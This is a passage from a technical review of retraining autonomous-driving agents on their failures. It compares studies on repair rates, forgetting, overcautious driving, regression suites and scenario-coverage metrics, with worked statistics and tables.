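They report only these percentage reductions, not how often the planner still failed. In another of their experiments, the unadjusted planner crashed in 51% of runs at the higher level of aggression. If it had failed at that rate in the test scenes before adjustment, the reductions would leave a failure rate of 32% to 36%.

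The number of failures may also have been small. A drop from 8 failures to 5 is a reduction of exactly 37.5%, and a drop from 10 to 7 is a reduction of 30%. If the counts were that low, one more failure after retraining would change the result by at least ten percentage points.

There are two reasons why a retrained agent may fail more often in new scenes than in those it practised. The practised scenes may have missed some failure regions, in which case engineers need more varied tests. Or the retraining may have repaired only the part of each region closest to the practised scenes, in which case they need to vary the stored failures more widely. They can find out which is more likely by testing the agent on slightly changed versions of the repaired scenarios. If it passes these but fails in new scenes, the tests have probably missed some failure regions. If it fails these too, the repair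 was too narrow.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, also compared practised and new scenes. Their method, SAGE, uses a learned model to predict danger a few moments ahead while the agent trains, rather than freezing the agent for testing. If the predicted danger crosses a threshold, a separately trained driver takes over, and the agent learns to imitate that driver's actions. They trained on 400 recorded scenes and tested on 100 others. In half of the tests, the traffic moved as recorded, and in the other half, altered vehicles threatened the agent. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, averaged over five random seeds.

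| Training method | Practised scenes, recorded traffic | New scenes, recorded traffic | Practised scenes, adversarial traffic | New scenes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier method that predicts danger | 9.8% | 12.4% | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 4.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 13.2% |

With recorded traffic, the SAGE agent had 75% fewer collisions than the ordinary agent in the practised scenes but only 58% fewer in the new ones. With adversarial traffic, the reductions were 77% and 70%. Some of this improvement may come from the second driver, which the ordinary agent did not have.

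The new scenes may have been harder, since the ordinary agent also crashed about 12% more often in them. Greater difficulty alone would have led the SAGE agent to crash in about 5.4% of the new scenes with recorded traffic, but it crashed in 8.8%. The difference is only three or four scenes out of 100, although there is a similar difference with adversarial traffic. As training removes more of the failures in practised scenes, results on those scenes seem to become a worse guide to results elsewhere.

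Gong and colleagues retrained and tested their agent on the same 272 difficult scenes. Over five rounds, its score for safety, progress and comfort rose from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100. During retraining, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. When the agent was tested in the same scenes with vehicles that reacted to it, the score rose from 65.3 to 78.4, a gain of 13 points instead of 23.

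They argue that the agent had not simply memorized the scenes. When they trained it on the human drivers' recorded paths through the same scenes, its score rose by only 0.1, so seeing the scenes again was not enough. The agent could still have memorized the corrections to its own mistakes. The gain with reactive traffic is better evidence against memorization, because the agent could not succeed there just by repeating the same movements at the same moments.

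The quality of the corrections also mattered. Versions that learned to return to the human driver's path, even after straying so far that this path might no longer be safe, never scored above 67.3. Versions that learned from a search for safe paths reached 79.5, even without practising corrections from earlier rounds.

Most of the full method's improvement came early. The score rose by 11 points in the first round, 7 in the second and only 0.5 in the fifth. Theory predicts this pattern if the first tests find the largest failure regions, though the later failures may also have been harder to repair.

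### Targeted retraining and more ordinary training

An agent may improve after retraining simply because it has trained for longer. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training separate agents, each limited to one million steps. They used 382 recorded scenes for training and 98 others for testing. The table gives crash rates in the test scenes, averaged over several random seeds.

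| Training scenarios | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| With threatening vehicles, using CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| With threats that an expert driver can survive | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| With survivable threats, favouring scenarios the agent will probably fail | 11.80% | 31.37% |

The agents trained with the full method crashed 37% less often in recorded traffic than those trained on recorded traffic alone (about 12 crashes in 98 scenes instead of 18), and 22% less often in adversarial traffic. Averaging over several training runs makes the result more reliable, but all the runs used the same 98 test scenes. The agents being compared were also trained separately, so the result doesn't show how much one agent improved after a repair.

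Mei and colleagues trained the generator to produce fewer unavoidable crashes by favoring threats that a rule-based expert survived. The expert knows where every other vehicle will go. This training cut the share of scenarios the expert could not survive from about 4% to 0.1%. The agents' crash rate in recorded traffic fell from 16.0% to 14.8%, but this change is smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

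Choosing scenarios to suit the agent's current weaknesses brought a larger improvement. Every 25,000 steps, a predictor estimated the agent's chance of success in each stored scenario, and training favoured those with the lowest. Mei and colleagues checked the tenth of cases in which the predictor was most confident of failure, and the agent had failed in 89% of them. Choosing scenarios by the agent's past results led to a crash rate of 14.9%, no better than choosing at random.

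Past results may have been a poor guide because the agent had changed since they were recorded. Stored failures could become outdated in the same way in a test-and-retrain loop, where an agent may learn to handle some of them early on and then keep practising them. Engineers could rerun the stored failures partway through retraining and remove those the agent now passes reliably, although they might need to keep a few to prevent forgetting.

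Wei and colleagues began with a much more experienced agent, already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. They trained it for another billion steps, either with ordinary self-play or with CounterPlay, which retries failed drives in other styles and teaches the agent the retries that succeed. They tested on 1,000 new tasks with a lot of interaction between vehicles, running each task with eight kinds of traffic. They repeated the retraining with three random seeds.

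| Original agent's result | Share of all runs | Repaired by ordinary self-play | Repaired by CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Collision, at fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Collision, not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The original agent completed 68% of runs, and the agent retrained with CounterPlay completed 79%. Judging from the table, more ordinary self-play raised the share only to about 69%. Most of CounterPlay's advantage came from cars that had waited too long to move. On another 1,000 random tasks, CounterPlay fixed 67% of the runs in which the original agent had run out of time, compared with 7% for ordinary self-play.

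In the agent's normal driving style, CounterPlay reduced at-fault collisions less than ordinary self-play did. They fell from 3.75% of runs to 2.57% with CounterPlay and to 2.17% with self-play. CounterPlay repaired more of the original collisions but also introduced new ones. The collisions it failed to repair could account for at most about 2.3% of runs, so at least a tenth of its collisions were new. In two driving styles that were more assertive, CounterPlay led to fewer at-fault collisions than self-play, with 1.8% against 2.8% in one style and 1.9% against 3.1% in the other.

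Giving the agent more practice near its failures did not help. Wei and colleagues restarted the simulation 0.8 seconds before each failure and continued ordinary training from there. The agent's overall score was 58.5 out of 100, compared with 58.7 after ordinary self-play and 66.6 with CounterPlay. When CounterPlay's retries had to use the original driving style, the score was only 59.8. The agent needed examples of a different way through the scene, and restarting 0.8 seconds before a failure was probably too late to change the outcome in many cases.

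CounterPlay found a usable correction for only about 36% of the failures it examined. For 41% of the failures, a retry met CounterPlay's conditions, and 88% of those retries succeeded again with fresh random numbers.

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar traffic. The original agent's own network controlled the vehicles in four of the eight kinds of traffic, and the other four included recorded vehicles and vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. CounterPlay's lead over ordinary self-play ranged from 5.7 points with a cautious version of the original network to 10 points with recorded vehicles. These results make it less likely that the agent had only learned to exploit copies of itself.

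### The results side by side

The table below compares the results on new scenarios where possible. In the studies by Mei and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, the first failure rate is for an agent trained without the method. In the other studies, it is for the same agent before retraining.

| Study | Test scenarios | Traffic or generator in the test | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
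| Dagdanov and colleagues | New, selected as dangerous | Three of the search methods also used for training | 5, for evaluation only | 2.7% to 32.8% afterwards, no figure before |
| Doreste and colleagues | New starting positions | Same adversary | 10 | 100% to 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | New scenes | Same generator | Not stated | 30% to 37.5% fewer failures |
| Mei and colleagues | New scenes | Recorded traffic | Several | 18.7% to 11.8% |
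| Mei and colleagues | New scenes | Adversarial traffic | Several | 40.3% to 31.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | New scenes | Recorded traffic | 5 | 21.2% to 8.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | New scenes | Adversarial traffic | 5 | 43.8% to 13.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | New scenes | Eight kinds, half of them from the original network | 3 | All failures 32% to 21%, at-fault collisions 3.8% to 2.6% |
| Gong and colleagues | Same scenes | Vehicles that react, unlike in training | Not stated | Score 65 to 78 out of 100 |

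In the experiments with new scenes, failures fell by 22% to 70%, and most reductions were close to a third. The largest were for SAGE, which had help from a second driver. Failures fell to zero only in one test, against the same adversary that the agent had practised with. These results support using targeted retraining to improve an agent that still fails often. The improvement can also extend beyond the stored failures, which the simple model of separate failure regions does not imply.

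These experiments do not show that repeating the loop will eventually remove almost all failures. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of new scenarios and each round of retraining removes a third of the remaining failures. It would take 19 rounds to reach one failure in 10,000 scenarios. The real number of rounds would probably be higher, because later rounds tend to achieve less, as they did for Gong and colleagues.

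There is also little direct evidence about the simplest version of the loop, in which engineers store only the failures from random tests and retrain on them. Dagdanov et al. stored the passes as well, while Doreste et al., Guo et al. and Mei et al. used generators designed to produce difficult scenarios instead of random ones. CounterPlay comes closest because it starts from failures in ordinary self-play, but it also searches for a better way to drive before retraining the agent.

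Most of these agents also failed often enough for a few hundred tests to reveal an improvement. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate before retraining and $p_2$ the rate afterwards. If a tester draws a separate random set of scenarios for each version, the number needed per version is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by a third from a failure rate of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 500 scenarios per version. That is five times as many as Mei and colleagues or Hu and colleagues had in their test sets. The self-play agent that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained had about one avoidable, at-fault collision in 8,800 scenarios. Detecting the same proportional reduction from that rate would take about a million scenarios per version. Running both versions in the same scenarios would reduce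 the number, but the tester would still need about 200,000, even if the retraining caused no new failures.

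## Experiments on forgetting and overcautious driving after retraining

Retraining lowered the overall failure rate in most of these experiments, but an agent can fail less often overall and still lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting. This happens because retraining adjusts the network to do better only on the current examples. If every example is a crash in which the agent braked too late, the agent learns to brake earlier, and it may also start braking in the middle of merges because no example trains it not to. Retraining can also make an agent overcautious, so that it avoids collisions by crawling or stopping.

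### Counting new failures

To measure forgetting, a tester runs the agent in the same scenarios before and after retraining and counts the four possible outcomes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scenarios:

| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 870 (pass-pass) | 30 (pass-fail) | 900 |
| Failed before | 70 (fail-pass) | 30 (fail-fail) | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

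The failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, but half of the 60 failures after retraining are new. A tester who reran only the 100 stored failures would see 70 repairs and none of the new failures. The tester couldn't detect them from the overall rate either, because it would also be 6% if retraining had repaired 40 failures and caused none.

Some results change by chance. If the traffic is partly random and an agent fails a scenario one time in five, it has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of passing the first run and failing the second, even without retraining. Training adds its own randomness. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, found that two versions of a planner whose training differed only in the random seed had different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. A few new failures in a small test may therefore be due to chance.

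### One task after another

A parking experiment shows how quickly forgetting can set in. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on four tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular spaces, spaces at 25 degrees, spaces at 50 degrees, and parallel parking. They compared several reinforcement learning algorithms, including the common algorithms PPO and SAC. PPO learns from fresh experience and then discards it, while SAC keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and continues to train on samples from it.

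PPO's success at perpendicular parking fell sharply once the next task began, while SAC's did not fall until about step 1.25 million, when it began to forget perpendicular parking too. SAC's buffer filled at step 1 million, when half of its samples came from perpendicular parking. New samples then replaced the oldest, and by step 1.25 million only a quarter of the buffer came from that task.

When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for each attempt, all the algorithms did about as well as when they trained on each task alone. The networks therefore had room for all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order of training. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which stores no old data and instead penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped PPO only slightly, reducing the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks from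 90 percentage points to 76 with the best settings. These tasks were new parking angles rather than failures, but retraining on a batch of similar failures changes what an agent practises just as abruptly.

### How much ordinary driving to mix in

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of mixing original training data with new scenarios in a test-and-retrain loop, which they call a data flywheel. Their agent, ReCogDrive, plans a path four seconds ahead from a camera image. They retrained it for four rounds on scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and varied the share of the mix that came from the original data, which consists of ordinary recorded driving.

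The target score is the share of test moments at which the agent's planned path would miss the pedestrian. These moments come from 200 sealed test scenarios, about five from each, starting half a second before the pedestrian becomes visible and ending while the car should be braking. The loss on the original task measures how much the agent's planned paths differ from human drivers' paths in ordinary scenes.

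| Share of original data | Target score | Change in loss on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.390 | |
| 0% | 0.796 | +41.3% |
| 50% | 0.767 | +4.3% |
| 67% | 0.744 | +4.6% |
| 80% | 0.751 | +5.4% |

When half the training data was original, the agent kept about 93% of the gain in the target score and avoided about 90% of the extra loss. Larger shares of original data brought no further benefit. Because the sealed scenarios come from only 20 streets, each score is uncertain by about 0.04. The ranking of the mixtures on the target score could therefore be due to chance, but the jump in loss without original data is much harder to explain by chance.

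A path can differ from the human one and still be safe, so a 41% higher loss does not mean 41% more crashes. The agent also only planned paths in these tests and did not drive, which can give misleading results. Over five rounds of retraining, another agent, AutoVLA, improved its target score from 0.261 to 0.579, and its loss on ordinary scenes fell by 13%. But when AutoVLA controlled the car in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before retraining. In two further rounds, the expert showed it what to do from positions it had driven into itself, and the collision rate fell to 12%.

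Mixing can also preserve one repaired skill while the agent learns the next. Luo and colleagues then taught both agents to stop at stop signs, with pedestrian scenarios making up half of the generated data. The pedestrian scores fell only slightly, from 0.579 to 0.569 for AutoVLA and from 0.765 to 0.733 for ReCogDrive. But both agents did worse at stop signs than versions that had never learned the pedestrian task. AutoVLA stopped correctly at 60% of stop lines, compared with 90%, and ReCogDrive at 36%, compared with 67%. The stop-line test had only ten independent approaches, so these percentages are rough.

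In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) inserted a threatening vehicle into reconstructed street scenes and retrained three agents with different shares of these adversarial scenes. Each agent then planned paths in new adversarial scenes and drove ten other scenarios in simulation. The driving score is the fraction of the route completed multiplied by a measure of safety and comfort, so higher is better.

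| Adversarial share | UniAD, planned collisions | VAD, planned collisions | DiffusionDrive, planned collisions | UniAD, driving score | VAD, driving score | DiffusionDrive, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 19.1% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.9% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
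| 100% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 16.7% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

All three agents' plans had the fewest collisions after training on the full adversarial set, but the agents drove best when adversarial scenes made up 25% or 50% of the training data. The best share is uncertain because each mixture had only one training run and the driving test had only ten scenarios. UniAD's drop at 75%, followed by a partial recovery, looks like noise. Even the full adversarial set contained some ordinary driving, because only 549 of its 700 scenes had a threatening vehicle.

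Planned collisions in ordinary scenes also fell for all three agents at 100%, so that test shows no forgetting. UniAD's driving score was lower at 100% because its plans led to more collisions and rougher driving. Stopping did not cause the drop, since UniAD completed 54% of the route on average, compared with 46% without adversarial data.

### Successive updates

An agent in service may be updated many times, and small losses of skill can add up. Li and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this. They train a deployed planner on seven groups of recorded street scenes, one group at a time, to imitate human drivers. The scenes are new data rather than cases the planner failed. Afterwards the planner drives 56 simulated scenarios, eight from each group. It passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays in the drivable area, travels in the right direction, and makes at least a fifth of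 the expected progress.

The experiments compared four ways to train two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Full retraining changes the whole network. The other three methods freeze the network and train small add-on modules. One does only this, another also uses up to 512 stored samples from each earlier group, and the third limits changes that would affect how the modules respond to earlier scenes.

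| Planner and method | Pass-pass | Fail-pass | Pass-fail | Fail-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full retraining | 13 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| PlanTF, add-ons | 20 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| PlanTF, add-ons and old samples | 23 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| PlanTF, add-ons with limited changes | 23 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Diffusion Planner, full retraining | 34 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, add-ons | 20 | 2 | 28 | 6 |
| Diffusion Planner, add-ons and old samples | 47 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
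| Diffusion Planner, add-ons with limited changes | 47 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Using old samples or limiting changes during retraining protected Diffusion Planner almost completely, but with either method alone PlanTF still failed 9 of the 32 scenarios it had passed before. The net gains of one and two scenarios are too small to count as improvements. In a larger test with 630 scenarios, all eight retrained planners drove worse than the versions they started from. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but still did not beat the original planners' driving scores, so forgetting earlier groups cannot be the only cause.

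The average can stay the same while many individual results change. Across 12 PlanTF runs, the planner lost 116 passes on groups it had already learned and gained 117 through later updates. The result also depends on when the tester measures it. One group of scenes caused most of the 28 new failures in the table. That group came last in the sequence, and when Li and colleagues moved it earlier, the next update largely undid the damage.

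Their results also confirm that planned paths are a poor basis for approving an update. The final planner drove worse than the original in all 12 PlanTF runs, even though its planned paths were closer to the human ones in 6 of them.

### Avoiding collisions by hardly moving

A stationary car rarely causes a collision, so a low collision rate can be a sign of overcautious driving. Retraining encourages overcaution if dangerous scenarios are much more common in training than on the road. Suppose the agent loses ten points for a crash and 0.1 for slowing down for a parked vehicle. The agent can't see whether a pedestrian is behind the vehicle, so slowing down gives a higher average score if there is a pedestrian behind more than one in 100 parked vehicles. If there is one behind only one in 1,000 on the road but in half of the training runs, the agent will learn to slow down for every parked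 vehicle. Imitation learning can have the same effect if the expert stops in every example with a parked vehicle.

Luo and colleagues therefore pair each pedestrian scenario with a control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left the controls out of ReCogDrive's training, its target score rose from 0.751 to 0.944. But in scenes without a pedestrian, its planned paths were on average only 22% as long as the expert's, compared with 67% for the version trained on the controls. Their check for unnecessary braking largely missed this because it covers only the first half-second of each path. It flagged 5% of the plans, within the 10% that they allow.

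A third agent, LAW, had a target score of 0.967 before retraining because it barely moved. In simulated drives it never hit a pedestrian, but it never got past the crossing point either. After five rounds, its progress in the control scenes had risen from 11% to 87% of the expert's, but its target score had fallen to 0.791, so judging by that score alone would have meant keeping the original version.

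ReCogDrive, too, learned mainly to slow down before it reached the parked vehicle, as the expert does. After five rounds, its planned path was noticeably shorter when the pedestrian appeared than in the matching control in only 18.5% of pairs. This caution may still be useful. On a closed track, a van controlled by the retrained agent got past a pedestrian dummy safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before retraining. Without the dummy, the van's lowest speed was about the same as before retraining. The version with the best results in simulated drives got past the dummy safely in only two of five runs. With so few runs, chance could easily explain these differences.

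*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in collisions. The researchers retrained an agent separately for each of eight kinds of scenario and tested it on held-out routes, where its average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. The agent observes only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It can't tell how fast another car is approaching from the side, so a general habit of slowing down or waiting may explain much of the improvement. An overall score that covers collisions, progress and driving manners rose from 0.525 to 0.898, but an agent that mostly waited could also have raised that score by colliding less.

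The choice of which version to keep can add to the problem. Testers save several versions and keep the best because more training sometimes makes an agent worse. ReCogDrive's score, for example, fell from 0.751 to 0.701 when Luo and colleagues accepted the fourth round's version without checking that it had improved. Choosing by collision rate alone favours versions that stop, and choosing by results on the final test counts luck as improvement. Suppose ten versions all crash in 10% of scenarios, and each drives a separate random sample of 40, about the number of test cases that ScenePilot has for each kind of scenario. The best of the ten will show a collision rate of about 3% on average. Choosing on separate development scenes avoids this bias.

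### Remedies and their costs

Data mixing is the simplest protection, but engineers must keep the old data and devote part of every training round to it. With 80% original data, only one training example in five helps repair the failure.

Another option is to leave the original agent unchanged and add modules for difficult cases. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) train several small modules on the hardest 1% of cases. During driving, their system, R2SE, uses disagreement between the modules to judge whether a situation is unfamiliar to them and the original agent should take over. On 12,146 recorded test scenes, R2SE's planned paths scored 91.6 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the original agent's. In 220 difficult simulated scenarios, its success rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher, or about five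 scenarios. Retraining the whole network instead led to severe forgetting.

Freezing the original network is not enough to prevent new failures if the add-ons stay active everywhere, and Diffusion Planner had 28 of them. R2SE can switch the add-ons off, and Liu and colleagues also mixed ordinary driving into the training. The resulting system is more complicated and has to run several modules. If it switches wrongly, the old failure can return, or the add-ons can be used where they drive worse.

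Engineers can also restrict changes to situations from which the agent could have recovered, so that it doesn't learn to stop because of crashes that no manoeuvre could prevent. Xie and colleagues check during their search whether braking or swerving could avoid each collision. This check reduced the share of conflicts with no workable response from 15% to 1%, but like other such filters, it may discard some avoidable crashes. Luo and colleagues also remove scenarios in which the pedestrian appears at the wrong time or is too small to recognize. Without this filter, the target score was higher (0.804 rather than 0.751), but the agent reacted less often to the pedestrian and made less progress in the control scenes.

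None of these measures guarantees that an update is harmless, so engineers also need a regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios that every new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The suite should include old failures and ordinary drives in which the agent must make a minimum amount of progress. Luo and colleagues similarly require a new version's loss on ordinary scenes to be at most 10% above the original agent's. If they compared each version with the previous one instead, the loss could rise 61% over five rounds.

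The suite also needs types of scenarios that no update has covered. Li and colleagues kept one such group out of training. Diffusion Planner with old samples lost only one of its passes in the trained groups, but its average path error in the held-out group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. Li and colleagues also changed which copy of the planner's weights they used, which may explain part of the increase.

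A test suite that allows no new failures can block useful repairs. Each of the eight updates in the table caused at least one, so this rule would have rejected them all, even those with a single new failure that may have been due to chance. A small suite misses rare new failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an update adds new failures in less than 0.02% of scenarios would take about 15,000 fresh scenarios with no new failures.

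## Measurements of coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. The standard ISO 21448 calls for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", as Betschinske and colleagues point out, but practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established way of deciding when coverage is sufficient. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for three different quantities:

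$$C_{\text{parameter}} = \frac{\text{combinations of parameter values tried}}{\text{combinations possible}}$$

$$C_{\text{situation}} = \frac{\text{situation types met}}{\text{situation types on the list}}$$

$$C_{\text{failure}} = \frac{\text{kinds of failure found}}{\text{kinds of failure that exist}}$$

A tester can calculate parameter coverage from the scenarios alone. Situation coverage also requires a person or program to recognize what happened in each run. Failure coverage matters most for repair, but its denominator is unknown unless someone has planted the faults.

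### Combinations of parameters

Suppose a scenario has six parameters, such as two speeds, a gap, rain, light and road grip, and the tester allows five values for each. There are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, so 100 tests can cover at most 0.64% of them. Random testing would need about 47,000 tests to cover 95% of them and about 160,000 on average to cover them all.

The same 100 tests look far more thorough if the tester counts pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a short gap. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six parameters and 25 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 375 pairs. A random test has a 1 in 25 chance of containing any given pair, so 100 tests miss it with probability $(24/25)^{100}$, or 1.7%, and cover about 98% of all pairs. In general, if each parameter has $v$ values, the expected coverage of combinations of $t$ values after $n$ uniformly random tests is

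$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{v^t}\right)^n$$

| Parameters combined | Combinations of values | Expected coverage after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 375 | 98% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 55% |
| 4 | 9,375 | 15% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.64% |

If the agent always fails when heavy rain coincides with a short gap, 100 tests have a 98% chance of revealing it. If the failure also requires a high speed, the chance falls to 55%, and a fourth condition reduces it to 15%.

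Coverage also depends on how finely the tester divides each parameter. Here are the figures for 100 random tests with six parameters:

| Values per parameter | Possible combinations | Combinations covered | Possible pairs | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 79% | 60 | 100% |
| 5 | 15,625 | 0.64% | 375 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 | 63% |
| 20 | 64,000,000 | 0.0002% | 6,000 | 22% |

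Dividing a parameter's range coarsely gives a higher coverage figure but can hide failures. In the car-following example, the gap ranges from 10 to 120 metres, so the lowest of five values represents every gap from 10 to 32 metres. If the agent crashes only below 12 metres, a random test in that range has a 9% chance of revealing the failure.

A single test per combination also says little if the traffic is partly random. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the number of tests needed to estimate the success rate for one combination to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$:

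$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

An estimate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 tests. Doing this for all 15,625 combinations would take 2.9 million.

Arab and colleagues report 100% parameter-space coverage for their tests, in which a car must avoid a truck blocking a T-junction. They ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, times to collision and levels of road friction, enough to combine about 12 values of each parameter. They also identify the truck's speed and the width of the remaining gap as influences on the outcome. Twelve values of each of the five parameters would give 248,832 combinations, and 1,880 simulations could cover at most 0.8% of them.

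### Types of situation

A list of situation types avoids an explosion in the number of combinations, but someone has to write the list and label the runs. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers, such as losing grip or swerving around an object into another vehicle. People label a small number of recorded scenes, a model that interprets images learns from these labels to label more scenes, and a smaller model that needs less computation learns from the resulting labels.

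Labelling errors can inflate this kind of coverage, because one false label is enough to count a type as covered. If a labelling program wrongly reported each absent type in 1% of scenes, all 95 types would almost certainly count as covered after 1,000 scenes, whatever the scenes contained. A list based on human drivers may also omit mistakes peculiar to trained agents, such as driving around the line that marks a red light.

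Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe each traffic scene as a graph. Its nodes are the road users, and its links record who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. A program then searches each graph for 18 smaller patterns, such as a vehicle cutting in. Mühlenstädt and Bause applied this to 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA, where a script partly randomized the traffic.

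The 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the road users in these scenes, so a test set could include all 18 patterns and still miss the situations of the other 38%.

The simulated traffic also had a different mix of situations from the real traffic. A cut-out at an intersection, where a vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. Those six would be enough for the pattern to count as covered on a checklist. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% of scenes compared with 31.8%. Even where both datasets contained a pattern, some speeds were missing from the simulation. For example, it had few vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second in the lane next to a car that was following another. Mühlenstädt and Bause did not test a driving agent, so their results don't show whether these gaps hid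 failures.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes an early experiment that addressed this directly by using known faults. A simulated car had to find a target on a small road network while avoiding parked and moving cars. Hand-written rules controlled the car, rather than a trained policy. The researchers planted seven faults, one at a time, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings.

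Three distances described each map: from the car's start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 situation types. The guided method generated 20,000 random maps but ran only those of a type it had not yet tested. The random method ran every map it generated and had the same computing time. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

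| | Random | Guided by coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | 218 | about 170 |
| Situation coverage | 36% | about 80% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 4.50 | 5.05 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 20% | 27% |

The guided maps had more than twice the coverage of the random maps but revealed only 12% more faults per map, and both methods found every fault. The guided maps had longer routes and took longer to run, so the random method detected faults more often in the same computing time (about 980 times, compared with 860), although most of these detections were repeats. Coverage helped most with two faults that affected overtaking. For each of these, the share of runs that revealed the fault was 16 percentage points higher with the guided method, probably because a car on a longer route has to overtake more often.

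Hawkins and Alexander then ran the guided method for different lengths of time, which gave coverage between 37% and 68%. Differences in coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault.

The planted faults may have been too easy to trigger for coverage to matter. Hawkins and Alexander created 20 and chose seven that were easy to trigger, because the car's software already had so many other faults. About a third of runs had an accident even with no planted fault, and an accident with another cause still counted as a detection if the planted faulty code had run. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more useful for mature software, where the remaining faults are triggered only by unusual combinations of conditions.

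The random method covered 36% of the 216 types. If each of its 218 maps had been equally likely to be any type, they would have covered about 64%. Random choices about junctions and obstacles did not produce an even mix of situations, just as the randomized traffic in CARLA did not produce a realistic one.

The car-following experiment by Dagdanov and colleagues offers some indirect evidence on whether better coverage improves retraining. A grid of 8,192 evenly spaced tests puts one test in every cell, while the same number of random draws would leave about 37% of the cells empty. Yet the agent retrained with the grid had more collisions than the one retrained with random tests.

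### Counting only valid scenarios

Some newer simulators use a learned model to generate the surroundings, which can produce crashes that are not evidence of how well the agent drives. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between what the tester requested, what happened and what was valid. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian, and that run should not count towards the requested category. Of 360 runs they requested from one such simulator, 304 were complete and 56 only partial.

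Their method labels each run by features such as driving conditions, type of interaction, level of risk and type of failure. It then combines the coverage of single categories with the coverage of pairs:

$$C = \alpha \sum_d w_d\, C_d + (1-\alpha)\, C_{\text{pair}}$$

$C_d$ is the share of feature $d$'s categories that occurred at least once, and $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the same share for selected pairs of categories. The tester chooses the weights $w_d$ and $\alpha$, so two testers could report different coverage for the same runs.

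Cui and colleagues applied several selection rules to 1,219 events from simulator logs, and each rule selected 100 events. Of the 1,219, 230 were valid failures, 299 were valid and dangerous but had no confirmed failure, and 690 were simulation artifacts.

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
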